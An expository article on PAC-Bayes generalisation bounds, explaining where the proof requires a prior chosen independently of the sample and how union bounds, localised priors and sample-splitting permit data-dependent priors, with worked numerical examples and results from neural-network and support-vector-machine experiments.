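# Data-dependent priors in PAC-Bayes bounds and what they cost

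## What a PAC-Bayes bound says, and where its proof needs a fixed prior (1997–2004)

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that puts an upper limit on how often a randomised predictor will err on new data. The limit depends on the predictor's average error on the training sample and on a penalty that grows as training moves the predictor away from a reference distribution, the prior. Both are known once training ends. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability over the random draw of the data. The "Bayes" comes from the subject's origins. According to *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998 wanted guarantees for Bayesian-style prediction rules that would hold whether or not the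 prior beliefs were right.

The classical theorem's only condition on the prior is that it be independent of the sample used in the bound. This is awkward because the penalty is smallest when the prior is close to the trained predictor, and the obvious way to put it there is to look at data. Much of the later work concerns ways around the condition, each of which involves a trade-off. Understanding these trade-offs requires knowing which line of the proof uses the condition.

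### Risk, and the trouble with choosing after the fact

Suppose a sample S holds n data points, such as labeled images, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A predictor h has a loss between 0 and 1 on each point; in classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The *risk* R(h) is the average loss of h on fresh data from the same distribution. We can't compute it because we don't know the distribution. The *empirical risk* r(h) is the average loss of h on the n points of S.

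If a predictor h is chosen before the data arrive, its true risk R(h) is unlikely to exceed its empirical risk r(h) by much. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent bounded quantities, gives R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. But a learning algorithm picks its predictor after the data arrive, and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, points out that the inequality then no longer applies. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, since among enough poor archers, someone will hit the bull's eye by luck.

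If there are only M candidates, an old remedy is to require the inequality to hold for all of them at once, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(M/δ). In an example of Alquier's, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 points, and the bound on its risk at 95% confidence is 32.2%. The remedy fails when M is very large. Alquier's other example is a modest neural network whose weights are all +1 or −1, which has more than 2 to the power of a million possible settings. With 10,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is far above 1. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, because no predictor's error rate can exceed 1 anyway.

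PAC-Bayes bounds weigh the candidates instead of counting them. The *prior* P is a probability distribution over predictors, and so is the *posterior* Q, the distribution that training produces. Q may depend on the data in any way at all and need not come from Bayes' rule. To classify a new point, the randomised predictor draws a fresh h from Q and applies it. Write R(Q) and r(Q) for the averages of R(h) and r(h) over such draws. The *KL term*, or Kullback–Leibler divergence from posterior to prior, measures how far training has moved:

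KL(Q||P) = average over h from Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

The KL term is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is 0 when Q equals P and positive otherwise. If Q puts all its weight on one predictor h, the KL term is ln(1/P(h)), which equals the old ln M when the prior is uniform over M candidates. For two Gaussian distributions of the same width, it is half the squared distance between their centres, with distance measured in units of the prior's standard deviation. If the prior is continuous and Q is a single point, the KL term is infinite, so bounds for neural networks usually concern a distribution over weights around the trained ones.

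The theorem also uses the divergence between two coin flips, the *binary kl*:

kl(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

If a coin lands heads with probability p, the chance that n flips show a fraction q of heads is at most exp(−n·kl(q||p)). So when kl(q||p) is large, an empirical risk of q would be very unlikely if the true risk were p.

### The bound, with numbers

Choose a prior P independently of S, and a failure probability δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every distribution Q satisfies

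kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and its right-hand side is called the *complexity term*. The upper limit on the risk is the largest p for which kl(r(Q)||p) does not exceed the complexity term. No formula gives this p, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. This limit is called the *certificate*.

John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first version in 2001 and 2002. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, state it with the logarithmic term ln((n+1)/δ). Maurer (2013; first version 2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced this term to ln(2√n/δ). He describes the gain as "not spectacular", but it looks better when measured as confidence. At n = 10,000, if the earlier form he started from gives a limit with a failure probability of 1 in 100, his form gives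 the same limit with a failure probability of less than 1 in 10,000.

McAllester's bound, from 1999, is older and easier to read. Pinsker's inequality, 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q||p), turns the kl bound into the same shape:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / 2n ).

McAllester's own constants were larger. As Alquier quotes them, the logarithmic terms add up to ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8, divided by 2n − 1. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the sum before division is 34 nats, compared with 8.3 in the modern form.

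Suppose a classifier trained on 10,000 points has an empirical risk of 5%. The prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width, and training has moved the centre by 20 prior standard deviations, so the KL term is 20²/2 = 200 nats. With δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term is ln(200/0.05) = ln 4,000, or 8.3 nats, and the complexity term is 208.3/10,000 = 0.0208. The square-root form adds √(0.0208/2), about 10.2 points, to the empirical risk, which gives a certificate of 15.2%. The kl form gives a tighter certificate of 10.7%, since kl(0.05||0.107) is 0.0207, just under the complexity term. Repeating the calculation for other distances shows how the result depends on the KL term.

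| Distance moved (prior standard deviations) | KL term (nats) | Square-root form | kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 200 | 15.2% | 10.7% |
| 45 | 1,000 | 27.5% | 20.7% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 55.0% | 50.3% |

The kl form improves most on the square-root form when the training error is small. With a training error of 0 and the same 200 nats, the kl form gives a bound of 2.1% and the square-root form 10.2%, because the gap that the kl form allows between risk and empirical risk then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly, so this is the case that matters for them.

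The 95% in a certificate refers to the draw of the sample. The bound fails for at most one sample in twenty, and a reader can't tell from the certificate whether this sample is one of them. The certificate also applies to the randomised predictor, which draws a new h for every prediction. If the predictors instead vote with weights Q, the vote's error rate can be higher than R(Q), though Seldin shows that it never exceeds twice R(Q).

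### The proof, step by step

The argument is short, and most of it has nothing to do with probability.

**Change of measure.** Take any function f(h) of a predictor. For all distributions Q and P,

average over Q of f(h) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln( average over P of exp f(h) ).

This follows from moving the KL term to the left side, which becomes the average over Q of ln( exp f(h) · P(h)/Q(h) ). By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the left side is at most ln( average over Q of exp f(h) · P(h)/Q(h) ). The weight Q(h) in this average cancels the Q(h) in the denominator, leaving the average of exp f(h) over P.

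Now choose f(h) = n·kl(r(h)||R(h)), which is n times the discrepancy between the two risks of h. Because kl is convex, the discrepancy between the averages r(Q) and R(Q) is no larger than the average discrepancy. Hence

n·kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln M(S),

where M(S) is the average, over predictors h from the prior, of exp( n·kl(r(h)||R(h)) ). This holds for every sample and every Q, without exception. What remains is to show that M(S) is seldom large.

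**Exchange of averages.** M(S) contains the unknown risks, so nobody can compute it for the sample at hand, but the proof can control its average over all possible samples, the *exponential moment*. This is a double average, over samples S and, for each sample, over predictors h drawn from P. If P does not depend on the sample, one can reverse the order by drawing h from P first and averaging over samples with h held fixed. Seldin justifies this exchange in his proof with the words "because π is independent of S", where π is the prior.

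**The bound on the exponential moment.** After the exchange, we can bound the average for one predictor at a time, chosen without reference to the data. If the predictor has risk p, its number of errors k on n points is distributed like the number of heads in n flips of a coin with bias p. The probability of exactly k errors is at most exp(−n·kl(k/n||p)), and the quantity to average is exp(n·kl(k/n||p)), so each value of k contributes at most 1 to the average. Since k takes n + 1 values, the average is at most n + 1.

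That crude count gives Seeger's version of the theorem. Maurer noticed that the unknown p cancels, so the average is the same for every coin that can land both ways. For two flips it is 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5. He used Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the average stays below 2√n, which is 2.83 for n = 2. The average is also never less than √n, so a sharper estimate at this step could not remove the logarithm of n from the bound. The 2√n limit still holds when losses can fall strictly between 0 and 1, because a convexity argument shows that coin-flip losses are the worst case.

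By **Markov's inequality**, a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The mean of M(S) is at most 2√n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the sample satisfies M(S) ≤ 2√n/δ. Substituting this into the inequality from the first step and dividing by n gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Maurer considers this last step the loosest in the proof.

Only the exchange of averages uses the independence of prior and sample. The change of measure is an identity plus Jensen's inequality, and it would hold even if the prior varied with the sample. The coin-flip calculation concerns a single fixed predictor and involves no prior. Markov's inequality uses a mean, however that mean was obtained. Rivasplata and colleagues also identify the exchange as the step that needs a data-free prior, which lets one "swap the order of integration". Without such a prior, they note,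 the theorem still holds if the prior's true exponential moment replaces 2√n.

The proof also shows why the posterior Q, unlike the prior P, can depend on the sample. The only random event in the proof is M(S) ≤ 2√n/δ, and M(S) depends on P but not on Q. When this event occurs, the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously. An algorithm can therefore use the whole sample to search over every Q, choose the one with the smallest certificate, and report that certificate without correcting for the search. Seldin compares older bounds, which depend on the size of the whole class of predictors, to a buffet where guests pay at the door. In this analogy, a PAC-Bayes bound lets guests pay on the way out for what they took, with the KL term as the bill.

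### A prior that copies the training set

Suppose someone ignores the condition. The inputs come from a range so large that no two coincide, and each label is a fair coin flip, so every predictor has a risk of 50%. Training stores the labels of a 1,000-point sample in a lookup table, which returns 0 for any other input. The posterior puts all its weight on this table.

Suppose the prior also puts all its weight on the same table. Prior and posterior then coincide, so the KL term is 0. The empirical risk is also 0, because the table reproduces every training label. With δ = 0.05, the complexity term is ln(2√1000/0.05)/1,000, or 0.0071. For a training error of 0, the inversion has a closed form, 1 − exp(−0.0071), so the formula gives a risk of at most 0.71%, supposedly with 95% confidence. The true risk is 50%, and the same failure occurs on every sample, so an unlucky draw can't explain it.

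The proof fails at the exchange of averages, which relies on a prior fixed before the sample is drawn. Here each sample has its own prior, and the predictor from that prior always has training error 0 and risk ½. Since kl(0||½) = ln 2, M(S) equals exp(1,000 · ln 2) = 2^1000, a 302-digit number, for every sample. The proof uses an upper bound of 2√1000, about 63, on the average of M(S). That bound holds for a table chosen in advance, because such a table gets about half of the coin flips wrong and its training error and risk nearly agree, but it doesn't hold for tables copied from the sample. Replacing 63 with 2^1000 in the same algebra gives a limit of 50.1% on the risk, which is correct.

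With a legitimate prior, the same memorisation increases the KL term, whereas with the data-dependent prior it added nothing. Let P pick a table at random by flipping a coin for every possible input, and let Q be the distribution over tables that match the 1,000 training labels, with coin flips everywhere else. The training error is again 0. But only 2^−1000 of the prior's weight lies on matching tables, so the KL term is 1,000 · ln 2, or 693 nats, which is 0.69 nats per memorised label. The certificate is therefore 50.4%, no better than guessing.

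The prior must not depend on the data points used in the bound, but it may depend on anything else. It can come from a designer's experience, a random number generator, or one part of a sample if the bound uses only the rest.

### What a prior need not be

Despite its name, the prior P need not express what anyone believes about the predictors before seeing data, and the guarantee does not depend on such a belief being correct. No step of the proof assumes that the data, or the best predictor, came from P. Rivasplata and colleagues call the prior an "analytical device", which the learning algorithm may or may not use. One can train a network by any method, put a Gaussian around the final weights, compare it with a Gaussian chosen independently of the sample, and compute a valid certificate.

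The posterior need not come from Bayes' rule either. A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the loss function, which Bayes' rule does not take into account, so the distribution that minimises the bound is typically not the Bayesian posterior. Alquier shows that the minimiser of Olivier Catoni's version of the bound, in which the KL term enters linearly, is the *Gibbs posterior*. It reweights the prior by the exponential of minus a constant times the empirical risk, so that predictors with fewer training errors gain weight.

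A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not invalid. Wu and colleagues explain that if the prior puts little weight on the predictors that turn out well, the posterior has to move far from it, which increases the KL term and loosens the bound. In the last row of the table above, for example, the certificate of 50.3% is useless for a classifier with a training error of 5%, but it still holds with 95% confidence. The bound holds even if the prior gives no weight to the region where training ends, because the KL term is then infinite and the limit on the risk is 1. Early users of the bounds had little information for choosing a prior, so they kept their priors close to uniform and accepted large KL terms.

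## Choosing among priors fixed in advance, and priors defined by the unknown distribution (2002–2017)

Someone who doesn't know which prior will suit the data can write down several before seeing the data, then use the data to choose one. Every prior on the list meets the theorem's condition, but the chosen one does not, because the choice depends on the sample. A union bound over the priors fixes this by adding a term to the bound, similar to the ln M it adds when covering M candidate predictors.

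### Paying for a choice from a list

Let P_1, P_2, … be a list of priors, possibly endless, and give each a positive weight p(j) so that the weights sum to at most 1. Both the list and the weights must be in place before anyone draws the sample. For each j separately, apply the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with failure probability δ·p(j) instead of δ. The chance that at least one of these bounds fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every j and every posterior Q satisfy

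kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P_j) + ln(1/p(j)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Since all the bounds hold at once, j can depend on the data in any way, including by computing every certificate and keeping the smallest. Allowing this choice adds ln(1/p(j)) to the KL term in the bound, or ln k for k priors of equal weight.

For priors on separate sets of predictors, Alquier obtains the same ln(1/p(j)) penalty by combining the priors into one mixture P, which draws j with probability p(j) and then draws a predictor from P_j. The mixture is fixed without the data, so the classical theorem applies to it directly. Because P(h) is at least p(j)·P_j(h), KL(Q||P) is at most KL(Q||P_j) + ln(1/p(j)).

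Choosing among priors fixed in advance usually loosens the bound very little. Picking one of 1,000 equally weighted priors adds a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which increases the complexity term by 0.000115 when n = 60,000. For a classifier with a training error of 2%, a KL term of 1,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the error bound rises from 5.71% to 5.72%. The choice offsets this penalty if it lowers the KL term by 6.9 nats. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians of the same width with centres 45 standard deviations apart, a prior whose centre is about 0.15 standard deviations closer is enough.

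The same ln k penalty covers a choice among k earlier training runs, provided that none of them used the sample. For example, if a laboratory has trained 1,000 networks on other data and centres a prior on each, it can use the new sample to pick the best prior for a penalty of 6.9 nats. The number k must include every run that the laboratory could have picked using the sample, even those it discarded after looking at the results.

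If the runs did use the sample, the union bound has no valid bounds to combine. For example, suppose 1,000 runs each produce a copy of the lookup table that memorises 1,000 coin-flip labels, along with a prior concentrated on that copy. Adding ln 1,000 to the formula raises the supposed certificate from 0.71% to 1.4%, but the true risk is still 50%. The added term accounts only for selecting a prior, not for information the prior already contains about the sample.

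### The width of a prior around a random initialisation

John Langford and Rich Caruana used this device in 2002 to choose the width of a Gaussian prior for networks with two hidden units. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* extended it to networks with up to 2.4 million parameters. To their knowledge, theirs were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more parameters than training examples.

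The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 55,000 training images. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights w₀, with the same variance v for every weight. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy put a Gaussian around the trained weights. They then adjusted its centre, its separate variance for each weight, and the prior's variance v to minimise a version of the bound.

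The centre w₀ is valid because it was generated randomly, without using the data. It is also a much better centre than zero because of the network's symmetry. Reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A prior centred at zero gives equal weight to all 600! orderings of 600 units, while the posterior is concentrated on one. Spreading the posterior over all the orderings could reduce the KL divergence by at most ln(600!), about 3,240 nats, but Dziugaite and Roy judged the calculation intractable. Random starting weights already favour one ordering, and training tends to keep it.

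The variance v did depend on the data, so it needed the union bound. The permitted values were 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, each about 1% below the last, with weights 6/(π²j²), which sum to 1. The union bound therefore adds a penalty of 2 ln j + 0.5 nats. At e⁻⁶, where the optimisation started, j is about 370 and the penalty is 12.3 nats. For a variance a thousand times smaller, the penalty would have been 14.4 nats.

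| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL term (nats) | Training error | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 × 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 20.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 × 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 × 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | vacuous | 50.3% |

The errors are for the randomised predictor, and the certificates hold with probability 96.5%. The last row is a useful check because a network trained on random labels has nothing to generalise, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

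With true labels, the certificates are about five to six times the test error. The union bound contributes little to this gap, since removing its 12.3 nats would lower the 16.1% certificate by about 0.02 percentage points. Almost all of the penalty comes from the KL term, which a list of candidate priors can do little to reduce. Offering just ten values for each coordinate of the prior's centre would add 471,000 · ln 10, or 1.1 million nats, about 20 times the sample size. Lists are better suited to choosing one or two numbers, such as the prior's width. The certificates in the table are now mainly of historical interest, as Alquier cites a later one of 2.79% on MNIST, obtained with a prior learned on part of the sample.

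### A prior that nobody can compute

Although the prior must be independent of the sample, nobody has to know what it is, so one can define it through the unknown data distribution. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, builds such a *distribution-dependent prior* from an ordinary base prior P:

P_β(h) is proportional to P(h) · exp(−β·R(h)).

The number β, an inverse temperature in the language of statistical mechanics, sets how strongly the prior favours predictors with low true risk. With β = 0 it is just P. Catoni calls the technique *localisation*. (The prior with the smallest average KL term, the oracle prior, is the posterior averaged over all possible samples, and it is equally unknown.)

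A bound with P_β in it is valid but useless until someone replaces the KL term with quantities that can be observed. The replacement is the Gibbs posterior G_β, which has the same formula with the empirical risk r(h) in place of R(h). The argument below is a simple version that uses Hoeffding's inequality where Catoni has sharper estimates. Writing out the definition of P_β gives

KL(Q||P_β) = KL(Q||P) + β·R(Q) + ln( average over P of exp(−βR) ).

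The last term contains the true risk of every predictor. By the change-of-measure inequality, which is an equality for Gibbs distributions, replacing R with r in that term lowers it by at most β·[r(P_β) − R(P_β)]. Since P_β doesn't depend on the sample, r(P_β) is an ordinary average of n independent quantities with mean R(P_β). Hoeffding's inequality says that it exceeds this mean by at most ε = √(ln(2/δ)/2n), except with probability δ/2. Hence, for every Q,

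KL(Q||P_β) ≤ KL(Q||G_β) + β·[R(Q) − r(Q)] + βε.

The unknown gap R(Q) − r(Q) is still on the right, but it is also the quantity that a PAC-Bayes bound limits. The linear version of the bound states that λ·[R(Q) − r(Q)] is at most KL(Q||P_β) + λ²/8n + ln(2/δ), again except with probability δ/2, for any λ fixed in advance. Substituting and collecting the gap on one side gives, for β below λ,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + [ KL(Q||G_β) + λ²/8n + βε + ln(2/δ) ] / (λ − β).

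The right-hand side now depends only on the sample and chosen constants. G_β acts as the prior, although it depends on the same data points used to compute the empirical risk. The drawback is that the denominator is λ − β instead of λ. When β = λ/2, for instance, this doubles the contribution of every term in the brackets.

Q can equal G_β, which makes the KL term 0, but the remaining terms prevent the abuse that the lookup table illustrated. With n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the best λ for each β, they add 1.4 percentage points to the training error at β = 1,000, 5.6 points at β = 6,000 and 50.6 points at β = 60,000. A Gibbs posterior with a small β depends only weakly on the sample, so it overfits little. As β grows, it concentrates on the predictors with the fewest training errors, including a memorised table, and the bound becomes vacuous.

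In *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010) proved sharp bounds within this framework and used it to study what makes a class of predictors complex. They also proposed algorithms that control complexity relative to the unknown geometry of the data distribution, and extended localisation to more practical learning methods.

### What localisation gains, and why networks have seldom benefited

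The gain is easiest to see in theorems that compare a Gibbs posterior with the best predictor available. In a model with d parameters, a base prior spread over the whole parameter space typically puts a weight of order n^(−d) on the predictors whose risk is within about 1/n of the best, so a posterior concentrated on them has a KL term of order d ln n. A localised prior already puts more weight near those predictors, which reduces the KL term to order d. Alquier shows that the gap between the average risk and the best predictor's risk then falls from order √(d ln n / n) to √(d/n). Under a condition on the noise, which holds, for example, if the best predictor never errs, the gap falls from order d ln n / n to d/n.

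With a finite set of predictors, localisation reduces how much high-risk predictors add to the bound. Suppose that ten of a million predictors never err and that each of the others has a risk of at least 5%. With n = 10,000, Alquier's ordinary theorem bounds the average risk of the Gibbs posterior by 0.55%, and the localised theorem bounds it by 0.18%. The ordinary bound contains ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, while the localised one contains little more than ln 10, or 2.3. The bound is three times smaller, rather than six, because the localised theorem has a constant twice as large.

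For models with many parameters, the constants can cancel the gain. In the error-free case, Alquier's localised bound for a d-dimensional model is 24d/n, and the ordinary one is 4d·(1 + ln(n/2d))/n. The localised bound is smaller only when n exceeds about 300d. That threshold is only a rough guide, because Alquier did not aim for the best constants, but Catoni also warns that more refined bounds generally improve on simpler ones only asymptotically, and that whether a sample counts as small depends on the ratio of examples to parameters. Catoni expected people working with images or speech to have small samples in this sense, and advised them to try the simplest bounds first. Dziugaite and Roy's sample was small by this measure, since even their smallest network had about six parameters per training image.

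The observable term KL(Q||G_β) is also hard to compute, because it contains the logarithm of the average of exp(−βr) over the base prior. Catoni considered posteriors of this kind computable with the Monte Carlo methods of Bayesian statistics, but this average is very hard to estimate for a large network. For example, with two classes, nearly every network drawn from the base prior misclassifies half the images, and so contributes exp(−3,000) to the average when β = 6,000. If networks with no training errors have a total prior weight of exp(−2,000), they dominate the average, and its true logarithm is about −2,000. No feasible number of random draws would include one of these networks, so a simulation would return −3,000. The estimated KL term would then be 1,000 nats too low, and the certificate would be invalid. Replacing the logarithm with 0, its largest possible value, is safe, but the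 resulting KL term is no smaller than the one for the base prior.

As of 2021, Alquier knew of no application of localisation to neural networks, and noted that users must also calibrate both λ and β. The 2.79% certificate on MNIST uses a prior learned on part of the sample, with a KL term that can be computed directly.

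## Learning the prior on one part of the sample (2006–2012)

The simplest way to get a tractable data-dependent prior is to split the sample. Any method can be used to learn the prior from one part, S1, as long as the PAC-Bayes bound is evaluated only on the other part, S2. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) traces the technique to Seeger's *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2002). *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2006) applied it to support vector machines. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) extended the method and tested it on more data.

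### Why the bound still holds

Let S1 contain m of the n points and S2 the other n − m. Write P₁ for the prior learned on S1 and r₂(Q) for the empirical risk on S2. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the whole sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r₂(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P₁) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ) ] / (n − m).

The proof conditions on S1. Once S1 is fixed, P₁ is a fixed distribution, and S2 still consists of n − m independent draws from the data distribution because the two samples are independent. The classical theorem therefore applies to S2, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. This is true for every possible S1, and the overall probability of failure is the average of these conditional probabilities, so it is also at most δ and no union bound is needed.

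When the prior used all 1,000 points, the lookup table that memorises coin-flip labels got a false certificate of 0.71%. If the prior and posterior instead both put all their mass on a table that stores only the 500 labels in S1, the KL term is still 0, but the table gets about half of the labels in S2 wrong. The formula then gives a bound of 58.2%, which is above the true risk of 50%.

The posterior can still be trained on all of S, because only the prior has to be independent of S2. For a fixed S1, the bound holds for every Q at once, including those that depend on both parts. Ambroladze and colleagues trained their final classifier on the whole training set, and remarked that this "might at first appear as 'cheating'". An ordinary test set plays no part in training, but the advantage of also training on S2 can be small in practice. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How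 good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, note that split-sample certificates usually come close to the bound S2 would give as a test set for a model trained on S1 alone.

With Gibbs posteriors, splitting the sample can leave the final predictor exactly unchanged. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) describes a first stage that reweights a base prior by exp(−λ₁r₁), where r₁ is the empirical risk on S1, and a second that reweights the result by exp(−λ₂r₂), where r₂ is the empirical risk on the rest of the sample. If S1 contains m of the n examples, and λ₁ = λm/n and λ₂ = λ(n−m)/n, the two factors multiply to exp(−λr), the factor for a single stage on all the data. Only the bound changes, because its KL term is now measured relative to the first stage's output instead of the base prior.

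### What the split costs

The denominator falls from n to n − m, and the empirical risk counts only the points in S2. Suppose the posterior has the same empirical risk on S2 as on all of S. Then the split gives a smaller certificate than a data-free prior P exactly when

[ KL(Q||P₁) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ) ] / (n − m) < [ KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

Ignoring the logarithms, the split tightens the bound only if it reduces the KL term by a larger fraction than it reduces the sample. If S1 takes half the data, the KL term must fall by more than half. For Gaussians of equal width, the distance between the centres must then fall by more than a factor of √2.

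The earlier classifier moved 20 prior standard deviations and had a training error of 5% on 10,000 points, which gave a certificate of 10.7%. Using half the points to learn the prior and the other half to compute the bound lowers the certificate only if the KL term is below 96 nats, which corresponds to a distance of 13.9 standard deviations. If the learned prior is 5 standard deviations from the final weights, the certificate falls to 7.2%.

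The logarithmic term makes the condition stricter, because a better prior does not reduce it. Dividing it by half as many points nearly doubles its contribution, which matters most when the sample or the original KL term is small.

Equal empirical risk is also an assumption. A training method that fits S1 more closely than S2 will have a higher error on S2, which raises the certificate. The lower error on S1 does not offset this, because the certificate's empirical risk term excludes the points used to learn the prior.

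Wu and colleagues point out that the formula also discards the evidence in S1 about the prior's own risk, so it treats a prior trained on ten points the same way as one trained on ten thousand. Their 2024 recursive bound recovers this evidence.

### An example with a million hypotheses

Suppose there are 2^20 hypotheses and the posterior puts all its weight on one that makes no errors on 1,000 points. Under a uniform prior, the KL term is 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats. With δ = 0.05, the logarithmic term adds 7.1 nats, and the certificate is 1 − exp(−21.0/1,000), or 2.08%.

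If 500 points are now used to eliminate hypotheses, and 2^5 = 32 hypotheses make no errors on S1, a uniform prior over these 32 gives a KL term of 3.5 nats. The logarithmic term is 6.8 nats, so the certificate is 1 − exp(−10.3/500), or 2.03%. The KL term is three quarters smaller than without the split, but the certificate is almost the same. The split breaks even at about 40 remaining hypotheses, and with 64 it would give a worse certificate than not splitting.

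| Hypotheses at the start | Points in S1 | Hypotheses left | Certificate without split | Certificate with split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 500 | 2^5 | 2.08% | 2.03% |
| 2^20 | 500 | 2^10 | 2.08% | 2.71% |
| 2^20 | 200 | 2^5 | 2.08% | 1.30% |
| 2^20 | 900 | 1 | 2.08% | 5.82% |
| 2^100 | 500 | 2^5 | 7.36% | 2.03% |
| 2^9 | 500 | 1 | 1.33% | 1.35% |

In the last row, splitting the sample gives a worse bound even though S1 identifies the right hypothesis and the KL term drops to 0. With only 512 candidates, the KL term was already small without the split, so removing it doesn't make up for the data used to learn the prior. The fourth row also has a perfect prior, but only 100 points remain to compute the bound.

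The number of hypotheses that survive depends on the risk of the wrong ones. A hypothesis with risk p makes no errors on m points with probability (1−p)^m. If every wrong hypothesis guesses at random, 30 points almost always eliminate all of them, and the certificate from the other 970 points is 0.73%. If every wrong hypothesis has a risk of 1%, 500 points still leave about 6,900 of them, and the certificate from the other 500 points rises to 3.08%.

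Each point in S1 reduces the KL term by −ln(1−p) on average, as long as wrong hypotheses remain. It also reduces the denominator by one, which offsets a KL reduction of [KL(Q||P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n nats relative to the unsplit bound. Apart from the slight change in the logarithm, splitting therefore tightens the bound when p is higher than the unsplit certificate, whatever the size of S1. Here the threshold for an even split is about 2%. Learning the prior from data helps if the data rule out predictors that are clearly worse than the existing guarantee, but not if they only separate good predictors from slightly better ones.

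### Letting each half serve the other

Nothing prevents the two parts from exchanging roles. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) uses each part to build a prior for the bound on the other, then combines the two bounds. With an even split, give each bound a failure probability of δ/2. Because the binary kl is convex, averaging the bounds gives

kl( r(Q) || R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q||P₁) + KL(Q||P₂) + 2 ln(4√(n/2)/δ) ] / n,

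where P₂ is the prior learned on S2. The empirical risk now covers all n points and the denominator is n again, but the numerator has two KL terms and two logarithmic terms. If each half leaves 32 hypotheses in the example, the certificate is 2.17%, slightly worse than with the one-way split. The exchange makes the empirical risk less dependent on which points fell into S2, but it does not remove the cost of splitting.

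Splitting the sample is useful when the predictors come from data. For a majority vote, for instance, one may want to train the voters as well as their weights. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) trains one set of voters on each half of the sample and evaluates that set on the other half. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) uses the same construction.

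### The support vector machine experiments

A support vector machine maps each input to a vector of features, often in a space of very high dimension, and separates the two classes with a plane. The unit vector w defines this plane. Ambroladze and colleagues randomised the classifier by drawing its weights from a Gaussian of width 1 centred at μw. A larger μ reduces the effect of the noise. The normalised margin of a point measures how clearly w classifies it. At μ = 10, a point with a normalised margin of 0.2 has a 2.3% chance of misclassification. With a prior centred at the origin, the KL term is μ²/2, or 50 nats at μ = 10.

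The new prior is a Gaussian centred at ηw₁, where w₁ is the unit vector of a machine trained on S1 and η is a length. For a posterior centred at μw, the KL term becomes ‖μw − ηw₁‖²/2. If θ is the angle between w and w₁, the best η is μ cos θ, which leaves a KL term of μ² sin²θ/2. If S1 takes half the data, then, ignoring the logarithms, the split tightens the bound when θ is less than 45 degrees. At 30 degrees and μ = 10, the KL term falls from 50 nats to 12.5.

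The best length is unknown in advance, so Ambroladze and colleagues also tried lists of J candidate lengths between 1 and 100, adding ln J to the bound. They took four benchmark data sets from the public UCI repository and split each at random 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. The table gives their average bounds when half the training set was used to learn the prior, and the test error of the classifiers selected with ten candidate lengths.

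| Data set (examples) | Prior at origin | Split, one length | Split, ten lengths | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (569) | 33.4% | 39.8% | 30.6% | 7.2% |
| Image segmentation (2,310) | 25.4% | 30.0% | 18.4% | 5.6% |
| Waveform (5,000) | 19.8% | 22.2% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Ringnorm (7,400) | 21.2% | 26.5% | 10.9% | 2.6% |

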